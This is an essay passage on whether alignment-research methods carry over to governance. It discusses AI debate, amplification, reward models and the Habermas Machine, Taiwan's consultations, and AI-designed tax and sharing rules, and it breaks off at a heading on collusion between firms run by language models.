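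Amplification, Christiano's proposal for training an AI system to imitate a person with several assistants, needs no opponent. A person who can't answer a question splits it into smaller ones, the assistants answer those, and the person combines the results. The assistants can split their own questions in the same way. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) uses the name "factored cognition" for splitting a difficult task into subtasks that each take a person a manageable time to solve. If each official works for at most one hour and passes on five smaller questions, three levels of splitting allow 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 hours of work on the original question.

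Debate can take much less of the judge's time. A city that wants the best of 1,024 bids could have officials compare them in a knockout tournament, which takes 1,023 pairwise comparisons. In a debate, one expert names the bid they consider best, the other tries to name a better one, and the mayor makes a single comparison. But both experts have to know all the bids.

*Solving math problems by relay*, a LessWrong write-up, describes an experiment in factored cognition that split maths problems among participants. Each participant had ten minutes before the next one took over. One problem about prime numbers had a clear intermediate step, a fast test of whether a number is prime, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Other problems seemed too large for ten-minute turns, and participants spent some turns tidying the notes for whoever came next.

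Studies of online labour have also had mixed results. *CrowdForge* (Kittur, Smus and colleagues, 2011) had some workers outline a short encyclopaedia article, others collect facts and others write paragraphs. Readers rated the resulting articles higher than those written by single workers. *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine, 2017) followed six teams building websites to a fixed plan and found that the plan often prevented them from adapting. The parts of a website depend on each other far more than the paragraphs of an encyclopaedia article do, so a change to one part can break another.

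### What companies show about splitting problems

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks ordinary companies have already tested this idea. He argued in 2022 that anyone who has worked in an office with more than a dozen people has seen how badly humans split up problems. He accepts that some work, such as assembly-line production, splits well. But amplification would have to split every part of a very large problem, and one part that nobody can divide without missing something important could spoil the whole answer.

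One critic pointed out that large companies achieve things no individual could. Wentworth replied that 100 people will naturally get more done in a month than one person. Amplification depends on whether they can still do so when each person does only a small piece of the work.

Another critic argued that managers get a distorted picture of who did what because everyone in a company gains by claiming credit and passing on blame. Economic theories of why companies exist, and of why markets are inefficient, depend on people having different interests. Many copies of one AI model might share a goal, in which case none would have a reason to take credit for another's work.

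Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who basically wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He thinks the main difficulty is finding out whose work made the difference, which is hard even when everybody is honest. He also expects errors to spread unintentionally. A worker far down the tree might send up a false but gripping warning, and people at each level would be more likely to pass it on than a duller message.

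Someone else in the discussion supported him with an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another, yet spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They replaced the rules with a charge of $1 for each "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, and then needed far less negotiation. Nobody had been cheating under the old rules, but the price let each housemate see how much risk a trip posed to the others.

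The critic wasn't persuaded, because an AI system, unlike a small start-up, could have almost unlimited free labour for working out such costs. Nobody in the discussion had evidence to show whether bad motives or missing information caused failure, and most organisations presumably suffer from both.

If self-interest is the main problem, amplification could work well with AI systems and still fail in a ministry, where officials would go on competing for credit. If the main problem is information, AI developers will face it too, and a method they find for tracing mistakes to their source might also help a ministry. The critic saw a way for AI systems to avoid the failures of human organisations, so the critic's view gives reformers less reason than Wentworth's to expect alignment research to help institutions.

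Debate avoids part of this difficulty because it assumes that each debater wants to win, as lawyers and rival contractors already do.

### Trials, peer review and audits

Institutions have their own procedures for judging experts, and debate would have to improve on them.

| Procedure | Who looks for flaws | What they gain by finding one | How the dispute narrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI debate | An AI system of equal ability | A better chance of winning | Each reply attacks one claim until the judge can check it |
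| Adversarial trial | The other side's lawyer | A better chance of winning | The parties agree on some facts and argue about the rest |
| Peer review | A few researchers, usually unpaid | Little | Reviewers choose what to comment on |
| Financial audit | Accountants whom the company pays | Little, and they may lose the client | Accountants check a sample of transactions |

The trial is the closest match, but a lawyer has to argue for the client, while the two AI systems in the original proposal may both give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Developers can also use the same model on both sides, whereas a rich company can hire a better lawyer than its opponent. Michael and colleagues list other well-known complaints about adversarial trials. Prosecutors in the United States have more money and better access to evidence than the defence, lawyers surprise each other with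 evidence they kept secret, and the cost of a long trial pushes people into plea bargains.

Many countries rely instead on a neutral magistrate who investigates the case. Michael and colleagues point out that an AI system can't just take this role, because getting it to seek the truth is the problem that debate is supposed to solve. A country with honest magistrates has already solved much of that problem, so the argument for debate is weaker there.

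Much of the theory is also older than AI debate. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that competition between interested parties can make up for a decision maker's lack of knowledge, provided the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed and they can't forge evidence. To narrow technical disputes in Australian courts, experts for both sides often write a joint list of the points on which they disagree, then question each other in front of the judge. Lawyers call this "hot-tubbing", and the civil courts of England and Wales adopted it in 2013. The halving rule from the school example is more specific than anything in that practice, and is probably the part of debate that would be new to a court.

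Peer review gives nobody a strong reason to find mistakes. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) put nine major errors into each of several papers, and reviewers for the *BMJ* found about three per paper. A second reviewer rewarded for finding errors might do better, but might also invent some.

Auditors have a reason to overlook mistakes if the company they inspect can replace them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories got randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the auditors' measurements. These auditors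 reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The regulator got better information by changing the auditors' incentives, without using debate.

### What a fair trial would measure

No court, regulator or government agency appears to have adopted a debate or amplification protocol from alignment research. In experiments on these protocols, participants answered questions with known answers, and wrong answers harmed nobody.

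A ministry could run a more realistic test using old construction projects whose final cost it already knows. Officials who don't know the outcome would judge whether each original estimate was within, say, 10 percent of that cost. The ministry would assign projects at random to one of three procedures: advice from one expert, a hearing with two opposed experts under the usual rules, or a debate in which both sides commit to a figure and then follow the halving rule. The single expert should be about as honest as real advisers, and all three procedures should have the same budget. Besides accuracy, the ministry should record how confident the officials were and whether the more skilful speaker won regardless of the facts. Comparing the hearing with the debate matters most, because courts already hold hearings.

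To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as big as the one at New York University (84 against 74 percent), the ministry would need to test each procedure on about 260 projects. Detecting a difference of five points would take more than 900 for each. Few ministries have built that many schools, but tax offices and insurers settle thousands of disputes a year, and many of those depend on a document that someone can check.

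## Finding out what a large group of people wants

A debate can establish whether a contractor padded an invoice, but not whether a city should spend its money on a school or on buses. That depends on what residents want, and a city council has only rough ways of finding out. An election gives each resident one vote every few years to cover hundreds of issues. A survey covers only the questions its designers thought of, and public meetings mostly attract people who have free time and strong opinions.

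AI developers also have to find out what people want, so they train reward models on people's choices. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since used reward models to help groups of citizens find common ground, a direct test of whether an alignment method can help institutions.

### How a reward model learns from choices

Most people find it hard to score an answer out of 100 but fairly easy to say which of two answers they prefer. A reward model turns these choices into scores. If it gives answer A a score of a and answer B a score of b, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

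P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that someone prefers A is about 73 percent. The chance is 50 percent if the scores are equal and about 95 percent if A's is 3 points higher.

During training, developers compare each prediction with the person's actual choice and adjust the scores in proportion to the error. Suppose they move each score by a tenth of the error. If the person picks A, as predicted, A's score rises by 0.027 and B's falls by 0.027. If the person picks B, A's score falls by 0.073 and B's rises by 0.073, because the prediction was further off. A real reward model is a neural network that computes scores from the text, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

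The prediction depends only on the gap between two scores. Adding 10 to both doesn't change the prediction, so we can't tell from the scores whether one person cares more than another. Developers who train a chatbot also usually pool everyone's choices, as if all users had the same taste. If 60 percent of users like formal answers and 40 percent like casual ones, the chatbot learns to be formal. A council that pooled its residents' choices this way would have trouble finding a plan that both sides could accept.

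### From one typical user to a group

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, changed the method to deal with disagreement. They recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, sorted them into small groups, and asked for written opinions on questions such as whether to renationalise the railways. A language model then wrote possible consensus statements for each group. The reward model used each person's written opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each statement.

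The researchers still had to combine the predictions. Suppose four members would rate a statement 7 out of 7 and the fifth would rate it 1, while all five would rate another statement 5. The first statement has a higher average (5.8 against 5) but a lower minimum (1 against 5). Bakker and colleagues used a formula from welfare economics that can favour the average, the minimum or something in between. In their tests, the setting made no reliable difference to how much people agreed with the chosen statement. Their main results use the average.

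Participants preferred the system's best statement to the best opinion written by another member of their group about 65 percent of the time. The comparison favored the system, since the other members had been giving their own views and weren't looking for a consensus. When the researchers secretly left out some people's opinions, those people agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less on the seven-point scale, which suggests that the system was responding to the particular group.

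### The Habermas Machine

Many of the same researchers then built the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher whose theory of democracy is based on free and reasoned discussion between equals.

A group of about five people considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member has five minutes to write a short opinion in private. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 group statements, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. The system treats these predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner. It repeats these steps to produce several winners, which the real members rank. Each member then writes a private criticism of the top statement, the language model uses the criticisms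 to draft revised statements, and the group ranks those too. Finally, everyone chooses between the best original and the best revision. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The system counts the votes with the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements and has a rule for cases where majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose three members want to lower the voting age and two don't, and they are choosing among three nearly identical statements in favour and one against. If everyone voted only for a favourite, the three supporters might each choose a different version, and the statement against would win with two votes. In a pairwise comparison, each of the three versions beats the statement against by three votes to two.

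The 2022 system had averaged predicted ratings instead. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later assessment of the Habermas Machine by members of its team, explains that averaging assumes one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's. Averaging may also help participants who exaggerate, just as Alice or Bob could get the whole cake by overstating how much they wanted it.

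### Comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group liked best. Groups preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's in 56 percent of comparisons. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers corrected for length.

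However, none of the mediators was a professional, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with one who was. Independent raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the group's opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The machine's larger advantage is probably speed, since it wrote in seconds what took people several minutes.

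The researchers also measured division with an index, the gap between the share of a group that agrees with a proposal and the share that disagrees. A group split 80 to 20 scores 60, and a higher score means less division. The index rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves it by 40 points, so the average rise was equivalent to about one person in every fifth group joining the majority. Among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions, the index didn't change.

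Opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. This was an exploratory finding, but it suggests that much of the benefit may come from the procedure, which a council could copy without AI. Mediators have used a similar procedure for decades. At Camp David in 1978, American negotiators rewrote a single draft more than 20 times in response to Egyptian and Israeli criticism.

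Minority opinions were reasonably well represented in the statements. Minorities made up 29 percent of a group on average, and by the researchers' measure their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revisions. But people's own views shifted towards the majority more often than away from it, so a minority could influence the statement and still lose support within the group.

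In April and May 2023, the team also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, while views on Brexit didn't change. Participants heard no expert evidence, which real assemblies normally provide. They answered the surveys immediately before and after each session, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted.

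No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison with human mediators, and no government appears to have used the Habermas Machine to make a decision.

### Criticism from political theorists

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the machine overvalues agreement and reduces citizens to writing and rating opinions. Participants never meet or question each other. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that Habermas himself didn't think discussion should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement as a fair account of the discussion even if they still disagree about the issue. They accept that people in private mediation can't read each other's body language or get to know each other, although the privacy also protects them from social pressure.

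Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a different worry in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT Research's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they suggested that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood how its designers' choices shaped the results. Many people may also decline to take part. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed Germans and found them less willing to join a discussion run with AI than one run by people. Their willingness varied with their attitudes to AI, so a city that used such a system might hear mainly from residents who like the technology.

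Size is also a problem, because while a group of five can check whether a statement reflects what they wrote, nobody can easily do this for 1,000 opinions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* treats this as a case of scalable oversight and suggests splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, with the tables grouped into ten clusters. The AI would find common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in each cluster, and finally among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level.

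This makes checking easier but could distort the result. If the majority decided at every level, 216 people could outvote the other 784 by holding six seats at each of six tables in each of six clusters. Random seating makes that very unlikely, and the machine doesn't simply follow majorities. But a small group's view could still disappear at the first level, and a council would have to test for that before relying on the final statement.

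*Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. That would save time, but people who never followed the discussion would have less reason to change their minds or to accept the result.

### Taiwan's consultations

Taiwan has gone further than most countries in connecting online consultation to government, and it began before DeepMind's work. In 2015 a volunteer-led process called vTaiwan used software called Polis to consult the public about Uber. On Polis, people write short statements and vote on each other's, but they can't reply, which makes quarrels less likely. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that have support in every group.

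For example, suppose 80 taxi drivers and 20 Uber passengers take part. One statement has the support of 95 percent of the drivers and 10 percent of the passengers, and another has the support of 75 percent of each group. The first has more support overall, by 78 votes to 75. But Polis can multiply the groups' levels of support, which gives about 0.10 for the first statement and 0.56 for the second. Like Nash's rule for the cake, this favours an outcome that both sides can accept. The Taiwanese government put several of the points of agreement about Uber into new rules the following year.

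The term "alignment assembly" came later, from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that began holding public consultations about AI under that name in 2023. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs joined in. The ministry's best-known assembly, in March 2024, was about fraud, because scammers were putting AI-generated likenesses of famous people in online advertisements. The ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and chose about 450 volunteers who reflected the population. They met online in groups of about ten, on a Stanford University platform with an automated moderator. Participants wanted platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements, and wanted platforms that failed to do so to compensate victims.

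In July 2024 Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that made large platforms verify advertisers and share liability for some losses. Audrey Tang, the digital minister until that May, has credited the assembly with shaping it. The timing is consistent with this, but the legislature had already imposed similar duties for investment advertisements in 2023, so a version of the law might well have passed anyway. The assembly probably made it easier for politicians to act against powerful companies, but that benefit is hard to measure.

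Despite its name, the assembly drew little on alignment research. In 1988, the political scientist James Fishkin proposed its basic method, in which a random sample of citizens discusses an issue in small groups. The automated moderator mostly managed speaking turns.

### Talk to the City

Polis counts votes, so it can't do much with a long comment or an interview. The AI Objectives Institute, which Eckersley co-founded on the idea that markets resemble AI systems, built Talk to the City to handle people's own words. A language model reads the material, extracts separate claims and sorts them by topic. An official can then click on a claim in the resulting report and read the comments it came from.

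Taiwan's digital ministry was an early user, but the tool has had more influence in Japan. Takahiro Anno, an engineer who finished fifth in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo, used it to sort voters' comments and revised his manifesto during the campaign. Tokyo's government later used the approach, which supporters call "broad listening", while preparing a long-term plan for the city.

The links let an official check that someone made a claim, but they don't show what the model left out. If 40 people complain about a bus route in 40 different ways, the model may file the comments under several topics and make the complaint look minor. *Agora* (2026) mentions earlier warnings that language models processing Polis data could introduce bias, misrepresent the data and have too much power over how it is interpreted. A city could test for omissions by having people list the claims in a random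 sample of the comments, then comparing that list with the report.

Other governments have combined Polis with language models. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to discuss the area's future and cast more than a million votes. Google's language models helped summarise the results.

### What alignment research contributed

| Part of the method | Where it came from | Example of its use |
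|---|---|---|
| Voting on short statements and grouping the voters | Civic technology | Polis |
| Random selection and small-group discussion | Political science | Taiwan's 2024 assembly |
| Private talks with a mediator | Professional mediation | Habermas Machine |
| Combining ranked votes | Voting theory | Habermas Machine |
| Turning paired choices into scores | Statistics | Habermas Machine |
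| Predicting each person's choices with a neural network trained on comparisons | Mainly alignment research | Habermas Machine |
| Extracting and sorting claims from free text | General progress in language models | Talk to the City |

The table lists one important part as coming from alignment research. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that a neural network could learn a reward from people's choices between pairs of short videos. Tessler and colleagues cite that work as a basis for their reward model. Developers had wanted the method for training AI systems, and DeepMind's researchers used it to build a tool for political discussion.

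There is also evidence that it helped. Tessler and colleagues tested versions of the machine with parts removed, and the later assessment concludes that the simulated election did the most to win people's support. The small reward model also predicted preferences better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model from 2024, because the researchers had trained it for this task. Today's models are far stronger, so that advantage may have disappeared. In the 2022 study, most of the gain came from training the language model on statements people had rated highly, and the reward model's final selection added only a little.

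Talk to the City arguably also depends partly on alignment research, since developers used reward models to teach chatbots to follow instructions. When Bakker and colleagues compared their system with a language model that had no such training, participants preferred the trained system more than 70 percent of the time. But nearly everything people do with a chatbot depends partly on alignment research in this way, so the connection is weak evidence about governance in particular.

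The Habermas Machine uses a named method from alignment research and has a measured benefit, but no institution has used it. Taiwan's assembly involved an institution and arguably led to a law, but most of its method predated that research. Neither is a complete example of a spillover from alignment research to governance, although the Habermas Machine comes closer than debate or amplification because researchers tested it on real political opinions.

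### Setting an institution's goal

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) goes beyond consultation. It describes governments and companies as the most powerful systems in existence, and proposes aligning both them and future AI with "the will of humanity". Konya works at Remesh, which makes software for large online discussions, and Turan was at the AI Objectives Institute.

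They define a person's will as all of her considered judgements about which futures she prefers, as far as these determine what she does. They put everyone's judgements into a table with one row per person. An institution's "alignment target" is the range of futures it tries to bring about. The target of a body that affects everyone, such as the United Nations, should draw on every row, while a local government's should draw only on the rows of the people it affects. An "alignment system" reads the relevant part of the table and chooses actions to match.

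Nobody could fill in such a table. A town with 100,000 residents and 500 proposals would need 50 million judgements. If each resident considered 20 proposals, the town would have 4 percent of them, and software would have to predict the rest. A reward model could do this, but most of the "will" would then be predictions of how people would judge proposals they had never considered.

Even with a full table, someone has to decide how to combine the rows to choose a budget. Konya and colleagues acknowledge this and don't recommend a rule. Choosing one is the hardest political part of the problem, because a rule that protects the worst-off person and a rule that adds up everyone's benefits can lead to different budgets.

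The proposal also assumes that someone can set an institution's goal. A mayor can promise to follow the table, but she still depends on her council, her staff and the next election. A company's directors answer to shareholders, who may not want to share control with everyone the company affects. The proposal offers a better signal of what people want but gives the powerful no new reason to follow it. Konya and colleagues also mostly describe transfer in the other direction, suggesting that AI developers use what people have learned from consulting the public on behalf of institutions.

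### Values with reasons attached

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman and colleagues object that reward models rely on preferences, which record what someone chose but not why. If a woman puts her career ahead of her friendships, the choice looks the same whether she is ambitious or afraid of disappointing her parents. They add that preferences make arguments look like differences of taste. A model can record that one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, but not the reasons that might have let them persuade each other.

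Written principles keep some of people's reasons, but Edelman and colleagues warn that political slogans can take them over. They propose thick models of value, which are meant to tell lasting values from impulses and addictions. These models would limit what counts as a value, as grammar limits what counts as a sentence, but people would still be free to choose their own values. Edelman and colleagues also want the models to represent shared goals and to apply old values to new situations. The latter might let a regulator respond to a new product without waiting years for a legislature.

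*What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes one fairly large test of a related idea. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how ChatGPT should answer difficult personal questions, such as one from a girl considering an abortion. It asked what people would pay attention to in such a situation, and participants then judged which values were wiser than others. Nearly 90 percent felt the process had represented them well. But they were advising a chatbot and didn't have to divide a budget or give anything up.

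A government that used thick models would need someone to decide which wants are real values. If smokers opposed a tobacco tax, for example, a health ministry might attribute their opposition to addiction and ignore it, while the smokers said they were defending their freedom. Edelman and colleagues reasonably criticise economists for relying on outside judgements when they "correct" people's preferences. Their own approach also needs such judgements, though it would at least make them visible. A ministry could reduce the risk of misjudging people's values by letting them reject its description.

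### From an agreed text to a decision

An example from Bakker and colleagues shows how a group can agree on a text without settling the question. They asked three people whether to lower speed limits. Two were broadly content with the limits, and one wanted lower ones to reduce pollution and deaths. The system wrote that the current limits were appropriate, but that the police should enforce them more strictly and drivers should learn more about fuel and pollution. That is sensible, but a transport minister still wouldn't know how many officers to pay for or which other service to cut.

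Broad agreement can also be too vague to use. The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* describes a public session in Washington, D.C., that used a different AI platform. According to the city's technology office, the main conclusion was that citizens wanted AI to make it easier to deal with the government. The city could say that almost any new website meets that wish. Groups would produce more useful results if they had to choose between plans with stated costs, though they would probably agree less often.

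The organiser's control over the question is harder to remove. In the Habermas Machine experiments, a language model wrote the questions from examples supplied by the researchers, who then removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández objects that this lets the AI system set the political agenda. The filtering was reasonable in an experiment, but a council with the same control could ask residents how to redevelop a park without asking whether they want it redeveloped. Polis is somewhat better because participants can add their own statements, although the organiser still picks the topic and usually writes the first few statements. A council could give opponents of its plan an equal right to propose questions.

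Officials can also ignore the answer. In France, President Macron promised in 2019 to pass on a citizens' assembly's climate proposals "without filter", but his government later weakened or dropped many of them. In Ireland, by contrast, a citizens' assembly recommended legalising abortion, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. Neither assembly used AI mediators, and a better-worded statement would have done little to change what the French government did. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI.

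Faster mediation may also save less time than it seems. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes how American patients, doctors and officials spent 20 years agreeing on a new way to allocate donated kidneys. A machine could have drafted compromises in seconds, but the participants would still have had to decide how to weigh a younger patient's extra years of life against an older patient's urgent need.

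An institution can commit to answering the public's recommendations before it asks for them. The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community set up a permanent citizens' council in 2019, and members of parliament must discuss the citizens' recommendations with them and give reasons for rejecting any. A city that wanted to use the Habermas Machine could adopt the same rule, but it would need to do so before it knew what residents would say.

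## Testing rules on simulated people before adopting them

A rule that most people want can still fail when people change their behavior in response to it. In 1696 England began to tax houses by their number of windows, and owners bricked up windows to pay less. Governments usually discover such responses only after a law takes effect. Some researchers hope to find them earlier by simulating people with computer programs that learn, by trial and error, how to profit under a draft rule. If the programs find a way around the rule, the government can change the draft before adopting it.

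Economists have simulated people for decades, but they usually wrote the simulated people's behaviour themselves. A modeller who hasn't thought of people bricking up windows to avoid a window tax won't include it. Past data can also miss responses to a new policy because, as the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976, people change their habits when policy changes. This helps explain why attempts to steer whole economies by optimal control disappointed. Programs that learn might find responses that nobody wrote down or recorded.

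Only some of this work comes from alignment research. Google DeepMind's researchers presented their first study of rules for sharing as a way to align AI with human values, and a 2026 study of collusion also belongs to the field, so both count in full as possible spillovers. The best-known project, on income tax, comes from machine learning for economics, and the search for tax loopholes comes from research on how well language models handle law, so neither counts in full.

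### Workers who adapt and a planner who sets taxes

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes a small simulated economy built at the software company Salesforce. Four workers collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. More skilled workers earn more per house.

Training has two loops. In the inner loop, each worker learns to get as much as possible out of its income after tax, minus the effort of working. Its utility is

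u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

C is the worker's money, L is its total labour, and η sets how quickly extra money loses value to the worker. In the outer loop, a planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of every tax year, and the government shares the revenue equally among the workers. The planner learns to maximise equality multiplied by productivity. Compared with an economy without taxes, it raised equality by 47 percent and lowered productivity by 11 percent, so the product rose by about 31 percent (1.47 × 0.89 ≈ 1.31).

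The loops can easily destabilise each other, because a new tax changes how the workers should behave, and their new behaviour makes the tax out of date. The researchers therefore introduced the costs of labour and taxes gradually. They also exposed the workers to random tax rates before the planner began to learn.

The main comparison was with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001, which calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to taxes. In a very simple economy, where the formula is known to be right, the planner found almost the same taxes. In the economy with houses and trade, the planner beat the formula by 16 percent.

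The lead was smaller in the second version of the work, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), at about 12 percent with four workers and 8.6 percent with ten. On another measure, which gives more weight to poorer workers, the lead fell from about 8 percent to 2 percent. Two group sizes are too few to establish a trend, but a finance ministry would want to know what happens with millions of workers.

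The formula did worse partly because it leaves out how workers affect each other. A higher tax on the best builder's top income made that builder buy less wood and stone, so the poorest workers earned less even though the tax didn't apply to them.

The workers also found a loophole. Suppose the tax is 50 percent on the first 100 coins a worker earns in a year and 10 percent on the rest. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total. One who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays only 60. The simulated workers learned to alternate between high and low incomes, though not under a schedule based on US federal income tax, where rates rise with income. They found this without instruction, which is encouraging. But tax economists have long known that annual taxes treat steady and uneven incomes differently, and in 1939 William Vickrey proposed averaging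 income over several years.

### The tax test with human participants

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues also tested an AI tax schedule on people in the United States recruited online. Groups of four played a version of the game for real money under each of four tax systems. The AI schedule did about as well as Saez's formula on equality multiplied by productivity, and better than having no tax. It beat all three alternatives on a measure that favoured poorer players.

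This is a respectable result for a schedule developed without human data, but it doesn't show whether the 16 percent lead would hold with real people. The simulated planner could change its rates every tax year, while the people played under a fixed schedule that had done only about as well as Saez's formula in simulation. The researchers also removed trading, because they couldn't design an interface that people found usable, and divided the income thresholds for the tax brackets by three, because people produced less than the AI workers. Some participants blocked others from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which the AI workers hadn't learned to do.

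The schedules would face other problems in politics. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, points out that the original planner took more than half of each extra coin at every income level, and up to 80 percent from people on lower incomes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of the tax systems depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on people responding only in ways the model includes. The simulated workers couldn't move abroad, hide cash or hire an accountant, which are the responses tax authorities worry about most. Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their results were not ready for use in real policy.

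### A sharing rule trained to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) started from the alignment question of whose values an AI system should follow when people disagree. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, they trained an AI system to design a rule for sharing money, and rewarded it when people voted for its rule over another.

Four players each receive some coins and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 percent, and a rule divides it among the players. If everyone gets an equal share, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4 coins from it, so each does best by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others contribute.

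Unequal incomes make the choice of rule harder. Suppose one player has ten coins and contributes five, while the other three have two coins each and contribute both. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins, which three common rules would divide like this:

| How the rule divides the fund | Richest player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| By the number of coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
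| By the fraction of their own coins each contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The last rule rewards poorer players for giving everything they have. But the richest player gets back only half of what she put in, so she has good reason to stop contributing. If she does, the fund shrinks for everyone.

The researchers recorded about 4,000 people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how those people contributed and voted. They then trained the rule to win the votes of these simulated players. They tested it on new people and used the new data to improve both the simulated players and the rule.

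The final rule won 66 percent of people's votes against equal shares, 61 percent against payment by coins contributed, and 54.5 percent against payment by fraction. In the most unequal games, it did no better than payment by fraction. It also won 63 percent against human referees, who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. The rule was similar to payment by fraction, except that players who gave less than about half their coins got almost nothing back.

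In one experiment, the researchers trained a second rule on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings, as in many economic models. This rule favoured the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes. When real people played under it, the richest player soon stopped contributing and the whole group earned less. About 57 percent of people preferred the rule trained on simulated players that imitated real people. When all players started with the same number of coins, the two rules were about equally popular, so the simple economic assumption was good enough in that case.

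This is one of the better candidates for a spillover, because real people with money at stake preferred the rule to several that humans had designed. But players in the game hadn't earned their starting coins and couldn't lobby for a different rule, whereas much of the real argument about redistribution is about what people have earned and who can lobby. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a rule trained to win majority votes could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and they say they don't support government by AI. No institution appears to have adopted the rule.

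### Managing a shared resource

The next study used a common pool that could run out, like a fishery. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, gave groups of four players a pool of 200 units. In each round, a manager gave each player some units, and the player decided how many to return. Returned units grew by 40 percent, up to a pool limit of 200. This time the researchers trained the manager to maximise the players' total earnings rather than their votes, so the link to alignment research is weaker.

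Simple rules did badly. When the manager gave everyone the same amount, players returned too little, and only 5 percent of games reached the fortieth round with all four still taking part. When it gave in proportion to what players had returned, 60 percent of games lasted that long, but never with all four players. A player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, so they had nothing to return and could never recover.

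The trained manager punished people more briefly. When a player returned too little, it usually cut them off for one to five rounds, then made a generous offer to bring them back. It also shared more equally when the pool was full. Players earned about 150 percent more than under the proportional rule, and their earnings were more equal. The pool lasted in 65 percent of games, and in about half of those all four players were still taking part.

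The researchers then wrote a simple rule that copied the main features. It divides part of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what players returned in the last round. The part divided equally is

w = (R / 200)²²

where R is the size of the pool. This is about 80 percent when the pool holds 198 units, 32 percent when it holds 190, and practically zero when it holds 100. The simple rule did as well as the trained manager in one experiment. In another, a retrained manager earned players slightly more but left them less equal.

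People clearly preferred the simple rule and thought it fairer. But the researchers had given them a full explanation of that rule and told them only the goal of the trained manager, so people may have liked the explanation as much as the rule. An agency could still use this approach without handing any decisions to an AI system. It would study the trained system, write down a rule that officials and the public can understand, and test that rule instead of the system.

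Real resources are rarely a single pool. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies the problem on networks, where each participant also acts as a local pool and exchanges take place locally, which is closer to the situation of farmers along an irrigation canal.

### When firms run by language models collude

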